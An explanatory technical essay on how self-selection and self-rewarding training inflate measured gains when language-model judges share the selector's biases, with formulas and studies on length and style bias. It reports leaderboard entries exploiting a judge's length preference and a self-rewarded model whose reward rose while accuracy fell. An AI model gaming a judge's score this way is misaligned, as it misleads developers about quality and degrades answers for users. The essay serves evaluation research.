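# Circularity in judging self-selection gains with language-model evaluators

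## How does a model select its own answers, and who scores the result?

In self-selection, a language model samples several answers to one request, rates them itself, and returns the one it rates highest. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a landlord to repair heating that failed three weeks ago. The model writes four replies, gives them 3, 4, 3 and 5 points out of 5, and returns the last. To test whether selection helps, a developer repeats the procedure on several hundred requests. A second language model then compares each returned reply with the reply the first model would have given without choosing. If the second model prefers the chosen reply on, say, 60% of the requests, the developer reports an improvement.

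The selector is the model or score used to pick among the candidates. The evaluator, which can be a person or a program, then scores the picked answers, and the reported gain is the improvement it measures. In the tenant's case, the selector and evaluator are both language models, and no person has read any of the replies.

### Three uses of self-judgment

A language model draws each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so repeated runs on one prompt give different answers. In best-of-n selection, the model samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score, without any change to the model itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, set n to 10, with nine random draws and one answer built from the most probable continuation at every step. They used separate judge models to select answers, but the procedure is the same when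 a model grades itself. For open-ended requests, another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored the selected answers.

Rejection sampling applies the same selection during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual steps: choose prompts, generate several answers to each, rank them with a reward model (a network trained to score answers numerically), and fine-tune the starting model on the top answers. In the self-selecting version, the model ranks its own answers. The textbook warns that the practical choices, including which prompts and which reward model to use, are poorly documented in the literature.

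Preference training also uses rejected answers, pairing each with a preferred answer to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and directly trains the language model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

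In self-rewarding training, the model generates its own training pairs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four replies to each new prompt and graded each reply three times on a scale up to 5. The researchers averaged the three grades and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring replies, discarding the pair if the scores were equal. Training on 3,964 of these pairs with DPO produced the next model, which wrote and graded the replies for the next round's 6,942 pairs.

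The grading instructions in that experiment add points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The fourth point requires, among other things, a reply "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". The selector was therefore instructed to favor one style of writing.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a general form of the loop in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. One set of parameters θ serves as both the answer generator π<sub>θ</sub> and the reward generator r<sub>θ</sub>. In each round, π<sub>θ</sub> produces K answers to every question, r<sub>θ</sub> scores them, the scores are used to form preference pairs, and training on those pairs updates θ. Each update therefore changes how the model scores answers as well as how it generates them.

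A model can reward its own answers without a grading prompt. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x), the log-probability that the model assigns to answer y given prompt x, as the self-reward. Answers that the model was more likely to write therefore score higher.

Large developers now use related methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a family of models in which the network being trained also grades attempts at hard-to-verify tasks, using written rubrics and a small set of human annotations. The network learns from these grades by reinforcement learning, without DPO pairs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a looser version, in which the judge starts as the developer's own fine-tuned model, is trained further on preference data, and compares each answer with a fixed reference. The judge's estimate of the answer's chance of winning is the reward.

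### Why open-ended requests have no answer key

A program can mark a mathematics problem by comparing the final number with the known solution, and code by running tests. The tenant's question has no single solution to compare with, because a good reply might be a draft letter, an explanation of the tenant's legal position, or a question about which country the tenant lives in. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered it extremely hard to write a rule-based marking program for such questions, and found older metrics that count overlapping words with a reference text ineffective. Adding more references would not solve the problem either, because it is difficult to collect a set diverse enough to cover all the valid answers (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

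"Better" therefore has to mean better in somebody's judgment, and it matters whose. It is more useful to define quality as how good the intended users would judge an answer to be, given enough care and information, than to define it as GPT-4's verdict. If GPT-4's verdict defined quality, a model that pleased GPT-4 more would be better by definition. The real gain from self-selection is the improvement in quality as the intended users would judge it under those conditions.

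The condition about care and information matters because the tenant may like a confident reply that gets the legal notice period wrong, until the landlord's lawyer points out the error. Quick human votes can miss such errors. Dubois and colleagues raise this worry about Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They note that voters may attend to surface features more than to facts. Careful people also disagree with each other. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, expert raters, mostly graduate students, agreed on 81% of first-turn comparisons, excluding ties. Human raters, like all other evaluators, therefore only approximate quality.

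### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model prompted with the user's request, one or more answers, and instructions for rating them. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the formats by input and output. The input can be one answer (pointwise), two (pairwise) or a longer list (listwise), and the output can be scores, a ranking or a selection. Sometimes the prompt also includes a reference solution, which helps mostly with mathematics.

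*SP^2DPO* (2026) reproduces the detailed judge prompt for Arena-Hard, a benchmark described below. The judge must first write its own answer to the request, then compare both candidates with it, correct any mistakes, and consider whether the candidates are helpful, relevant and concise. This probably makes the judge more attentive to errors, but it also means the judge evaluates the candidates partly against its own text.

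Scoring ten candidate answers one at a time takes ten calls. Comparing every pair takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 calls, and the answer with the most wins ranks first. Zhou and colleagues tested both protocols. Individual scoring needs fewer calls, though its scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to rate answers from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values, with identical scores in about 67% of comparisons between similar candidates for the same prompt. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9%.

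Ties matter because a selector that cannot separate the candidates has to pick at random. Landesberg gives a worked example with four answers of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector returns the 0.90 answer. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the expected quality of a random pick is their average, about 0.74.

Pairwise judging has a different problem called position bias, in which the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. This was a hard test, because even people sometimes cannot tell such answers apart. The standard remedy is to run the judge twice with the order swapped, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record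 a tie. Randomizing the order instead requires only one judgment per pair, and the bias averages out over many prompts.

A judge's verdict can still depend on the order in which it sees the answers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports consistent verdicts on 79.5% to 83.3% of pairs. Only the consistent pairs, 307 of 382, were used as preference data. The way ties are counted can also change the win rate. In the paper's evaluation, the trained model had 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties, which is a win rate of 83% (20/24) if each tie counts as half a win, or 90% (18/20) if ties are excluded.

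### What the benchmarks measure

Most published comparisons on open-ended requests are based on three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, Dubois and colleagues describe AlpacaEval 2, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge sees | Original judge | What the number means |
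|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions in 8 categories | One model's answers | GPT-4 | Average of 160 grades out of 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | The model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult user prompts | The model's answer and a baseline's answer, in both orders | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro, among others | Win rate against the baseline |

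A win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator prefers a system's answer to a fixed baseline's answer. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge estimates the probability f(z<sub>m</sub>, z<sub>b</sub>, x) that the model's answer z<sub>m</sub> to prompt x beats the baseline's answer z<sub>b</sub>, and the win rate is 100 times the average of f over the 805 prompts. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%, so a model at 20% is well behind GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. A rise from 20% to 25% means that the judge's average probability of preferring the model went up by five points, not that five more users in a hundred would be satisfied. The leaderboard also publishes a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate the result if the answers were equally long.

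Arena-Hard's judge gives finer verdicts, rating each pair of answers on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. It judges each pair in both orders, so each model receives 1,000 judgments. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates competitors' strength from match results, converts these into a win rate. A language model also helped choose the prompts. They came from a pool of 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries, and GPT-4 Turbo scored their quality before the final selection.

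All three benchmarks remain in use in 2026. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports both the plain and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Other papers have moved to Arena-Hard 2.0, which has 500 prompts on software, mathematics and similar subjects, plus 250 for creative writing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports results on that version with and without an adjustment for style. The developer's report *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) omits the adjustment so that its scores can be compared with those of other models.

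Arena-Hard's judges have changed more than its prompts. *EnGRICH* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the judge, while *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ran the Arena-Hard 2.0 prompts with five open-weight judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen3. Two papers can therefore report Arena-Hard scores from quite different judges, which makes the scores hard to compare.

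Some papers don't use these benchmarks. For writing tasks, *OPERA* (2026) uses AlignBench, HelloBench, WritingBench and the creative-writing part of EQ-Bench, and it relies on strong language models to evaluate the responses because the tasks are subjective. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) takes prompts from two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH, and computes win rates with judges that include three sizes of GPT-5.

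### Biases that order-swapping leaves in place

Three biases of model judges matter most for self-selection:

- Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing.
- Style bias is a preference for a certain presentation, such as lists, whatever the content.
- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text, or text like it, higher than its quality warrants.

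Asking a judge to compare two answers twice, in swapped order, does not correct biases unrelated to position. A judge that favours longer answers will pick the longer one both times, and the procedure will record a consistent win. Changing the evaluator does not help either if the new one has the same biases, and *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that judges can favour models similar to themselves. For open-ended tasks, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls the resulting risk "evaluator entanglement", in which related model judges supply both the training signal and the test score.

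## When does a judge's score stop being evidence of quality?

A judge's score stops being evidence of quality to the extent that its errors correlate positively with the score used to select the answer. The size of the judge's bias matters less than whether the selector shares it. A mild bias that the selector shares will inflate the measured gain, even though a judge with a stronger but unrelated bias can measure the gain correctly.

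### Splitting a score into quality, bias and noise

Consider several answers to one prompt, such as the four replies to the tenant. Let q be an answer's quality in the eyes of careful, well-informed users. The selector's score s and the evaluator's score t each have three parts:

s = q + b<sub>s</sub> + e<sub>s</sub>

t = q + b<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

The bias b is the part of a judge's error that would recur if the judge scored the same answer again, such as extra points for length. The noise e is the part that would change.

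Only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect selection. A judge that adds half a point to every reply changes neither which reply wins nor the gap between any two replies. A selector therefore has less variation to select on than the overall spread of scores suggests. In Landesberg's 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, 81% of the variance in the reference quality scores lay between prompts and only 19% between answers to the same prompt.

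Suppose q, s and t are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The winner among n answers then scores, on average, k(n) standard deviations above the mean selector score, where k(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. k(n) is about 0.56 for two answers, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. For large n it approaches √(2 ln n), which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also gives as an upper limit. Each extra answer therefore adds less than the one before.

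Jointly normal quantities have a straight-line relationship. An answer one point above average on s is therefore, on average, Cov(q, s)/Var(s) points above average in quality, where the covariance Cov measures how far two quantities vary together. Multiplying this slope by the winner's advantage of k(n)·sd(s) gives the real gain. The same steps with t in place of q give the reported gain:

real gain = k(n) · Cov(q, s) / sd(s)

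reported gain = k(n) · Cov(t, s) / sd(s)

Both gains are relative to an answer picked at random. The statisticians David and Galambos proved the general result, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates for use in a search algorithm.

The real share is the real gain divided by the reported gain. Since k(n) and sd(s) cancel,

real share = Cov(q, s) / Cov(t, s)

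If the noise is independent of quality and bias, the denominator equals Cov(q, s) + Cov(b<sub>t</sub>, s) + Cov(e<sub>t</sub>, e<sub>s</sub>). The reported gain is accurate when the last two terms are zero, however large the evaluator's errors are.

A perfect selector would gain k(n)·sd(q), and the formula predicts that an imperfect one will capture a fraction of that gain equal to the within-prompt correlation between q and s. Landesberg's comparison of five judges roughly matches this prediction. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores and captured 69.4% of the possible gain. Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.42 and captured 47.7%, GPT-4.1-mini 0.47 and 43.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.27 and 23.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B 0.23 and 18.6%. The formula failed in a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers each from a single model, where a correlation of 0.29 yielded only 2.2% of the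 possible gain. The sample was tiny, and 69% of the comparisons were ties, whereas the formula assumes continuous scores.

### A worked example

This example uses assumed values chosen for easy arithmetic. The selector picks one of four answers, so k = 1.03. Quality, selector bias and selector noise are independent, and each has variance 1. The selector's score therefore has variance 3 and standard deviation 1.73, and Cov(q, s) = 1. The real gain is 1.03 × 1/1.73 = 0.59 standard deviations of quality, compared with 1.03 for a perfect selector.

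The reported gain depends on who scores the winner:

| Evaluator | What t has in common with s | Cov(t, s) | Reported gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the study reuses the selection scores) | Quality, bias and noise | 3 | 1.78 | 1/3 |
| The same judge, scoring afresh | Quality and bias | 2 | 1.19 | 1/2 |
| A related judge, whose bias has covariance 0.5 with the selector's | Quality and some bias | 1.5 | 0.89 | 2/3 |
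| An unrelated evaluator | Quality | 1 | 0.59 | 1 |

The answers and the choice are the same in every row, so the users' benefit is 0.59 throughout.

A better selection procedure can raise the real gain without making the judge's reported gain more accurate. Averaging three independent gradings, as Yuan and colleagues did, would cut the noise variance to 1/3 and raise the real gain to 0.67, but the same judge scoring the chosen answers again would report 1.35, still twice the real gain. Sampling sixteen answers instead of four would raise the real gain to 1.02 and the judge's reported gain to 2.04.

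The real share can also exceed 1. If the evaluator's bias opposed the selector's, with a covariance of −0.5, the reported gain would be 0.30, half the real gain. This could happen if the selector favoured long answers and the evaluator favoured short ones.

### Reused noise and shared bias are different faults

An answer often wins partly because noise raised its score, and reporting the winning score counts that luck as improvement. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the mean winning bid was $10.01, because the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the value. Statisticians call the general practice circular analysis or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data first to select cases and then to draw conclusions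 about them.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect on tasks with answer keys, so a judge's taste could not affect the scores. One of their tests used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation questions from TREC, a question-classification task, the score rose by 38.8 percentage points on those questions but by only 19.2 on 600 questions not used for selection. On Banking77, which involves classifying bank customers' queries, the two gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. Luck affects the scores less when the validation set is larger. In longer runs on TREC, the validation score overstated the improvement by 26.5 points with 16 questions, but the overstatement disappeared with 256.

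Scoring on fresh data corrects this fault. When Hu and Tang rescored the first and last instructions from their own improvement loops on 64 unused questions, the average overstatement disappeared, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Fresh data do not correct a shared bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst fits a straight line to past outcomes and picks the treatment with the highest predicted outcome. The line fits the past data closely, but the chosen treatment achieves nothing, and splitting the sample in two does not prevent the error. Similarly, a judge that gives extra points for length will give them to new answers. Translation researchers call a version of this problem metric interference.

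A judge from a different company may still share the selector's bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which five language models acted as selectors. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that comparing judges with one another detects only biases that differ between them, so the comparison would not reveal a bias they all share.

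Whether a judge's error counts as noise or bias depends partly on the judge's settings. At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, a judge will usually give the same answer nearly the same score twice. If a quirk in how the judge handles one phrase skews the first score, it will then skew the second too, so the formula counts it as bias even if it follows no general pattern. Rescoring the answer with such a judge therefore corrects little, and in the worked example the reported gain would be closer to 1.78 than to 1.19.

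Bias also depends on the judge's instructions. In an experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges chose among 16 candidate programs per task, and unit tests established which programs worked. Under a strict instruction, Llama 3.1 8B was somewhat too harsh: the gap between its verdicts and the test results was −0.11. Changing one word to make the instruction lenient moved the gap to +0.72 on the same 1,920 programs. Some of this swing is probably general leniency, which would cancel out when calculating a gain. Still, a model with new instructions is better described as a related judge than as the same one.

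### What circular scoring leaves open

A gain measured by circular scoring can still be real. In the worked example, the gain measured with the same judge is twice the real gain, but the users are still better off by 0.59.

A reported gain of 1.19 fits other explanations equally well. When a judge rescores its own picks, the gain it reports depends on the variance of q + b<sub>s</sub>, and repeated rescoring cannot separate quality (q) from the judge's bias (b<sub>s</sub>). If quality had variance 2 and the judge had no bias, it would report a gain of 1.19, and all of that gain would be real. It would also report 1.19 if all the candidates were equally good and its bias had variance 2, but then none of the gain would be real. Telling these cases apart requires information about q from another source.

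The real gain can even be negative. Since Cov(q, s) = Var(q) + Cov(q, b<sub>s</sub>), selection makes answers worse if the selector's bias toward worse answers is strong enough to make Cov(q, s) negative. In the tenant example, this could happen if the selector gave confident replies higher scores and the most confident replies got the legal notice period wrong.

Suppose quality and noise still have a variance of 1, but the bias has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality. Then Cov(q, s) = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and Var(s) = 3.6. Choosing the highest-scoring of four outputs lowers quality by 0.11 on average, while rescoring with the same judge shows a gain of 1.41. Selection can lower quality only if the bias varies more than quality does. If both had the same standard deviation, even a perfect negative correlation would only reduce the real gain to zero.

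### Where the formula stops holding

The real share is meaningful only if quality and the evaluator's score are on a common scale. A grade out of 10 from GPT-4 and a tenant's satisfaction have no natural common unit, so researchers must estimate how many of the judge's points correspond to one point on the users' scale. Otherwise a judge that spreads its grades widely will seem to exaggerate, even if it ranks every answer correctly.

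Win rates cause a further problem because they cannot exceed 100% and do not rise in proportion to the gain. Suppose an evaluator prefers the system's answer with probability Φ(d/2), where d is the answer's lead over the baseline and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the system starts at a 50% win rate, the gains of 0.59 and 1.19 add 11.6 and 22.4 points. The ratio of the two increases is 0.52, close to the real share of 1/2. If the system starts at 90%, the same gains add only 4.3 and 7.0 points, and the ratio rises to 0.61.

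Comparisons between human and model judges are especially easy to misread, because a noisier evaluator has win rates closer to 50%. If people disagree enough that their preferences follow Φ(d/4), a gain of 0.59 raises their win rate from 50% to 55.9%. An equally unbiased but more consistent evaluator that follows the original formula would give 61.6%. A smaller gain among human raters therefore does not by itself prove that a model judge's score is inflated.

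The formula's assumption of joint normality matters most when there are many candidates, so the formula is a better guide to choosing among four or ten answers than among hundreds. It gives the same real share for four answers as for four hundred. In practice, as *Decision System Engineering* notes, the selector's score can keep rising with heavier selection while a more trusted "gold" score peaks and then falls. A straight-line relationship cannot produce that pattern. Extreme scores may come mostly from unusual errors, especially if the errors have heavier tails than a bell curve. Hu and Tang found a smaller departure of this kind when predicting how much of a winner's measured advantage was real. Their average prediction error was 0.064 when they assumed a normal distribution and 0.034 when they used the one they had observed.

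When the selected examples are used for training, the formula describes only those examples. The model may learn their length or style more easily than their accuracy, and in self-rewarding training each update also changes the selector. The share of the gain that is real can therefore differ between the trained model and its training data.

### Is model-on-model evaluation circular by construction?

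Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that a language model's approval of another model's output cannot justify that output at all. In their terms, a claim has warrant only if valid steps of inference connect it to observations. They make three assumptions about typical systems of language models and tools:

- The system treats statements from models and from tools as interchangeable.
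- It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
- Statements that a model generates can influence which claims the system accepts.

One model generates a claim, for example that a reply to the tenant is correct. The system passes the claim to a second model, which also labels the reply correct. The system records this agreement as an observation and treats the claim as better supported, although nobody has checked the reply against the law or asked a tenant. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. They conclude that circular justification is inevitable under their assumptions, and that neither a stronger judge nor calibration (adjusting a judge's scores to match known results) can remove it.

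Romanchuk and Bondar classify every language-model output as generated text that cannot count as an observation, so their conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions. They are right that a judge's verdict is not an observation of a user's reaction. A developer who presents a GPT-4 win rate as a measurement of user benefit makes the mistake they describe.

Romanchuk and Bondar's laundering argument concerns justification, and a score can carry information about quality without being an observation in their sense. Whether Cov(q, s) is positive is an empirical question, and they call their result "architectural, not empirical". Landesberg tested a model judge on 512 mathematics problems with known answers, and its picks captured 30% of the possible gain over random choice. The laundering argument also applies equally to a selector rescoring its own picks and to a model judge with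 completely unrelated biases, although in the worked example the real share is 1/2 for the selector and 1 for the judge.

A defender could reply that only the answer key showed that the mathematics judge was useful. This is the strongest part of the case, since evidence that a judge tracks quality must at some point come from outside the loop. But if a judge has predicted careful users' ratings well on a fair sample of similar requests, it seems reasonable to give its later scores some weight. Romanchuk and Bondar's rules don't allow this, because they accept only inference rules whose correctness has been established externally, such as mathematical derivations and verified algorithms.

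### What the guarantee for self-rewarding covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* reaches a much more optimistic conclusion, offering what it calls "rigorous theoretical guarantees" for repeated self-rewarding with log-probability as the reward. The main theorem, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

P[π<sub>T</sub>(y*<sub>T</sub> | x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ (1 / (γδ√N)) · [1/√c + √κ<sub>0</sub> / (1 + √(Nc))<sup>(T−1)/2</sup>]

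Here y*<sub>T</sub> is the model's most likely answer after T rounds of training, and N is the number of training examples per round. The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives that answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. On the right, κ<sub>0</sub> is large if the initial model spreads its probability over many answers. The constant c is the lowest probability the model ever gives its top answer, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its top answer and the runner-up. The theorem also assumes that the set of available models contains the ideal solution to the training objective.

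As T grows, the term with κ<sub>0</sub> shrinks exponentially, so a model that starts out undecided can become confident after enough rounds, given enough examples. This result is about the stability of training and does not involve q. If the model's most likely reply to the tenant is to wait another month, giving that reply 99% of the time satisfies the guarantee. The paper describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

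The constant c also makes the theorem hard to apply to long replies. Suppose the model's most likely reply has 300 tokens (words or word fragments), each with a probability of 0.9. The whole reply has a probability of 0.9<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Ignoring the other factors, N would have to exceed 50 trillion examples per round before the bound fell below 1 and ruled anything out. Probabilities this low are normal for open-ended requests, because an acceptable reply can be worded in a huge number of ways.

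The argument still needs a reason to think that likelier answers are better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) analysed the same reward in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and acknowledged that its usefulness is a "tacit assumption". They tested it by sampling 50 answers and returning the one with the highest log-probability. Across six tasks and seven models, this was often more accurate than always choosing the most probable next token. On a set of mathematics problems, one model's correct answers also tended to have higher log-probabilities than its incorrect ones. Cov(q, s) was therefore positive there, but they could establish this only because the problems had answer keys.

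Longer training can break the link between reward and accuracy even on mathematics. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and even with the most stable settings performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In a separate test, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the model's default answer was correct in only three cases, and in the other 22 it strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong.

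*Why Self-Rewarding Works* points out that models in earlier self-rewarding experiments improved quickly and then levelled off, as its theorem would predict. But a judge's score would also level off once the model had learned most of what that judge rewards, so the pattern does not show that quality improved.

Yuan et al. also selected answers by written grades rather than by log-probability, and the two methods can have opposite length biases. Log-probability favors short answers because every extra token lowers the total. At an average token probability of 0.5, a 50-token answer scores −35 and a 300-token answer scores −208. He et al. saw this effect in training, where rewarding raw probability led to overly brief answers. Model judges usually favor longer answers.

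## How much do length and style move a judge's score?

Most model judges give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers, but only the part of that increase beyond what informed people would give is bias. A reply that tells the tenant how to document the broken heating and what to do if the landlord ignores the complaint is both longer and better than one that covers only the documentation. If careful users would give the longer reply two extra points and a judge gives it three, one point is bias and the other two are part of q, the answer's quality.

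### Comparing judges' preferences with people's

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features separately: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were model rewrites. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote was the human verdict.

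The preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so the high rate alone doesn't show a bias. Prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about half. These judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

The paper's headline figure is that models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This overstates the bias, because random errors also cause disagreement. Two evaluators choosing at random would disagree on 50% of pairs despite having the same preferences. A more informative measure is the gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version, which averaged 20.5 percentage points for the reward models. But that gap was measured on deliberate exaggerations, such as a plain sentence about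 exercise padded with clinical phrases, whereas extra length in ordinary answers often adds useful content.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied unaltered answers to scientific questions. They used expert votes on 12,249 pairs of answers from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, and had four open-weight judges compare the same pairs in both orders. A regression estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, holding the other measured features constant. The table gives the change in that chance, in percentage points, when an answer's lead over its rival on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

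| Evaluator | Length (SciArena) | Length (ResearchQA) | Number of citations (SciArena) | Content missing from the rival answer (SciArena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 | +21.4 | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 | −2.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 | +1.4 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 | −0.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 | +2.0 | −12.8 | +9.2 |

On SciArena, three of the four judges clearly favored longer answers, while the experts did not. Noise in the experts' votes could have hidden a mild preference, since noisy votes shrink every effect toward zero. But noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if it cut Llama's effect to a third, the effect would still be +3.4, well above +1.0, the top of the experts' 95% confidence interval.

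On ResearchQA the bias changes direction, because the experts rewarded length more than any judge did. Llama's and Gemma's preferences for length barely changed between the two collections, while the human preference differed by more than 20 points. A judge with a fixed preference for length can therefore overvalue it on one set of questions and undervalue it on another. The ResearchQA estimate is less certain, partly because the sample is small. Every pair also compares GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an apparent preference for length could be a preference for whichever model tended to write more.

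Skywork, the only one of the four judges trained specifically to compare answers, showed no reliable length preference in either collection. When Hou and colleagues instructed the judges to ignore length, all four kept at least 97% of their original verdicts on SciArena.

### How a length-controlled win rate works

AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected because the people in its data also preferred longer answers. Leaderboard entries then exploited the judge's preference for length to a degree that probably would not have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues showed how easy this was by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers and comparing them with its standard answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%.

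Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt x:

P(system m beats baseline b) = logistic[(θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) + φ · tanh(d / sd(d)) + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>) · γ<sub>x</sub>]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term is the system's general advantage over the baseline. In the second term, d is the length of the system's answer minus that of the baseline's, sd(d) is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function keeps the length measure between −1 and 1, so each additional paragraph counts for less. The third term adjusts for difficulty, since the baseline may be much better at some instructions than at others.

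The researchers estimate the difficulty values γ<sub>x</sub> once, using all the systems. They then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each system, so adding a new system does not change existing scores. Finally, they set d to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

Suppose a system is as good as the baseline on every prompt, φ is 0.8, and the system's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, which gives the system a 65% chance of winning. Setting d to zero lowers the chance to 50%.

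The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across concise, standard and detailed prompts from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across the models tested, the relative spread between these prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. A 2023 version of GPT-4 that averaged 1,140 characters per answer, against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. A Mistral-based system that used best-of-16 and averaged 2,616 characters dropped eight places, as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The corrected leaderboard also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's ranking of models.

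However, the correction removes the whole effect of length, including any preference for longer answers that informed people would share. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes users want to compare systems as if their answers were equally long. If users value the extra material, a length-controlled win rate will underestimate a system that provides it.

### When the lengths do not overlap

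The regression can separate length from quality only if a system's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this requirement, which statisticians call positivity. If a system always writes more than the baseline, there are no data on how it would score at equal length, so the corrected score is an extrapolation.

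Suppose a system's answers average 2,000 characters longer than the baseline's, and this difference, d, has a standard deviation of 500. For nearly all prompts, d/sd(d) then lies between 2 and 6, and its tanh between 0.96 and 1.00. Because the length measure is almost constant, the regression cannot separate the judge's preference for length from the system's general advantage in quality.

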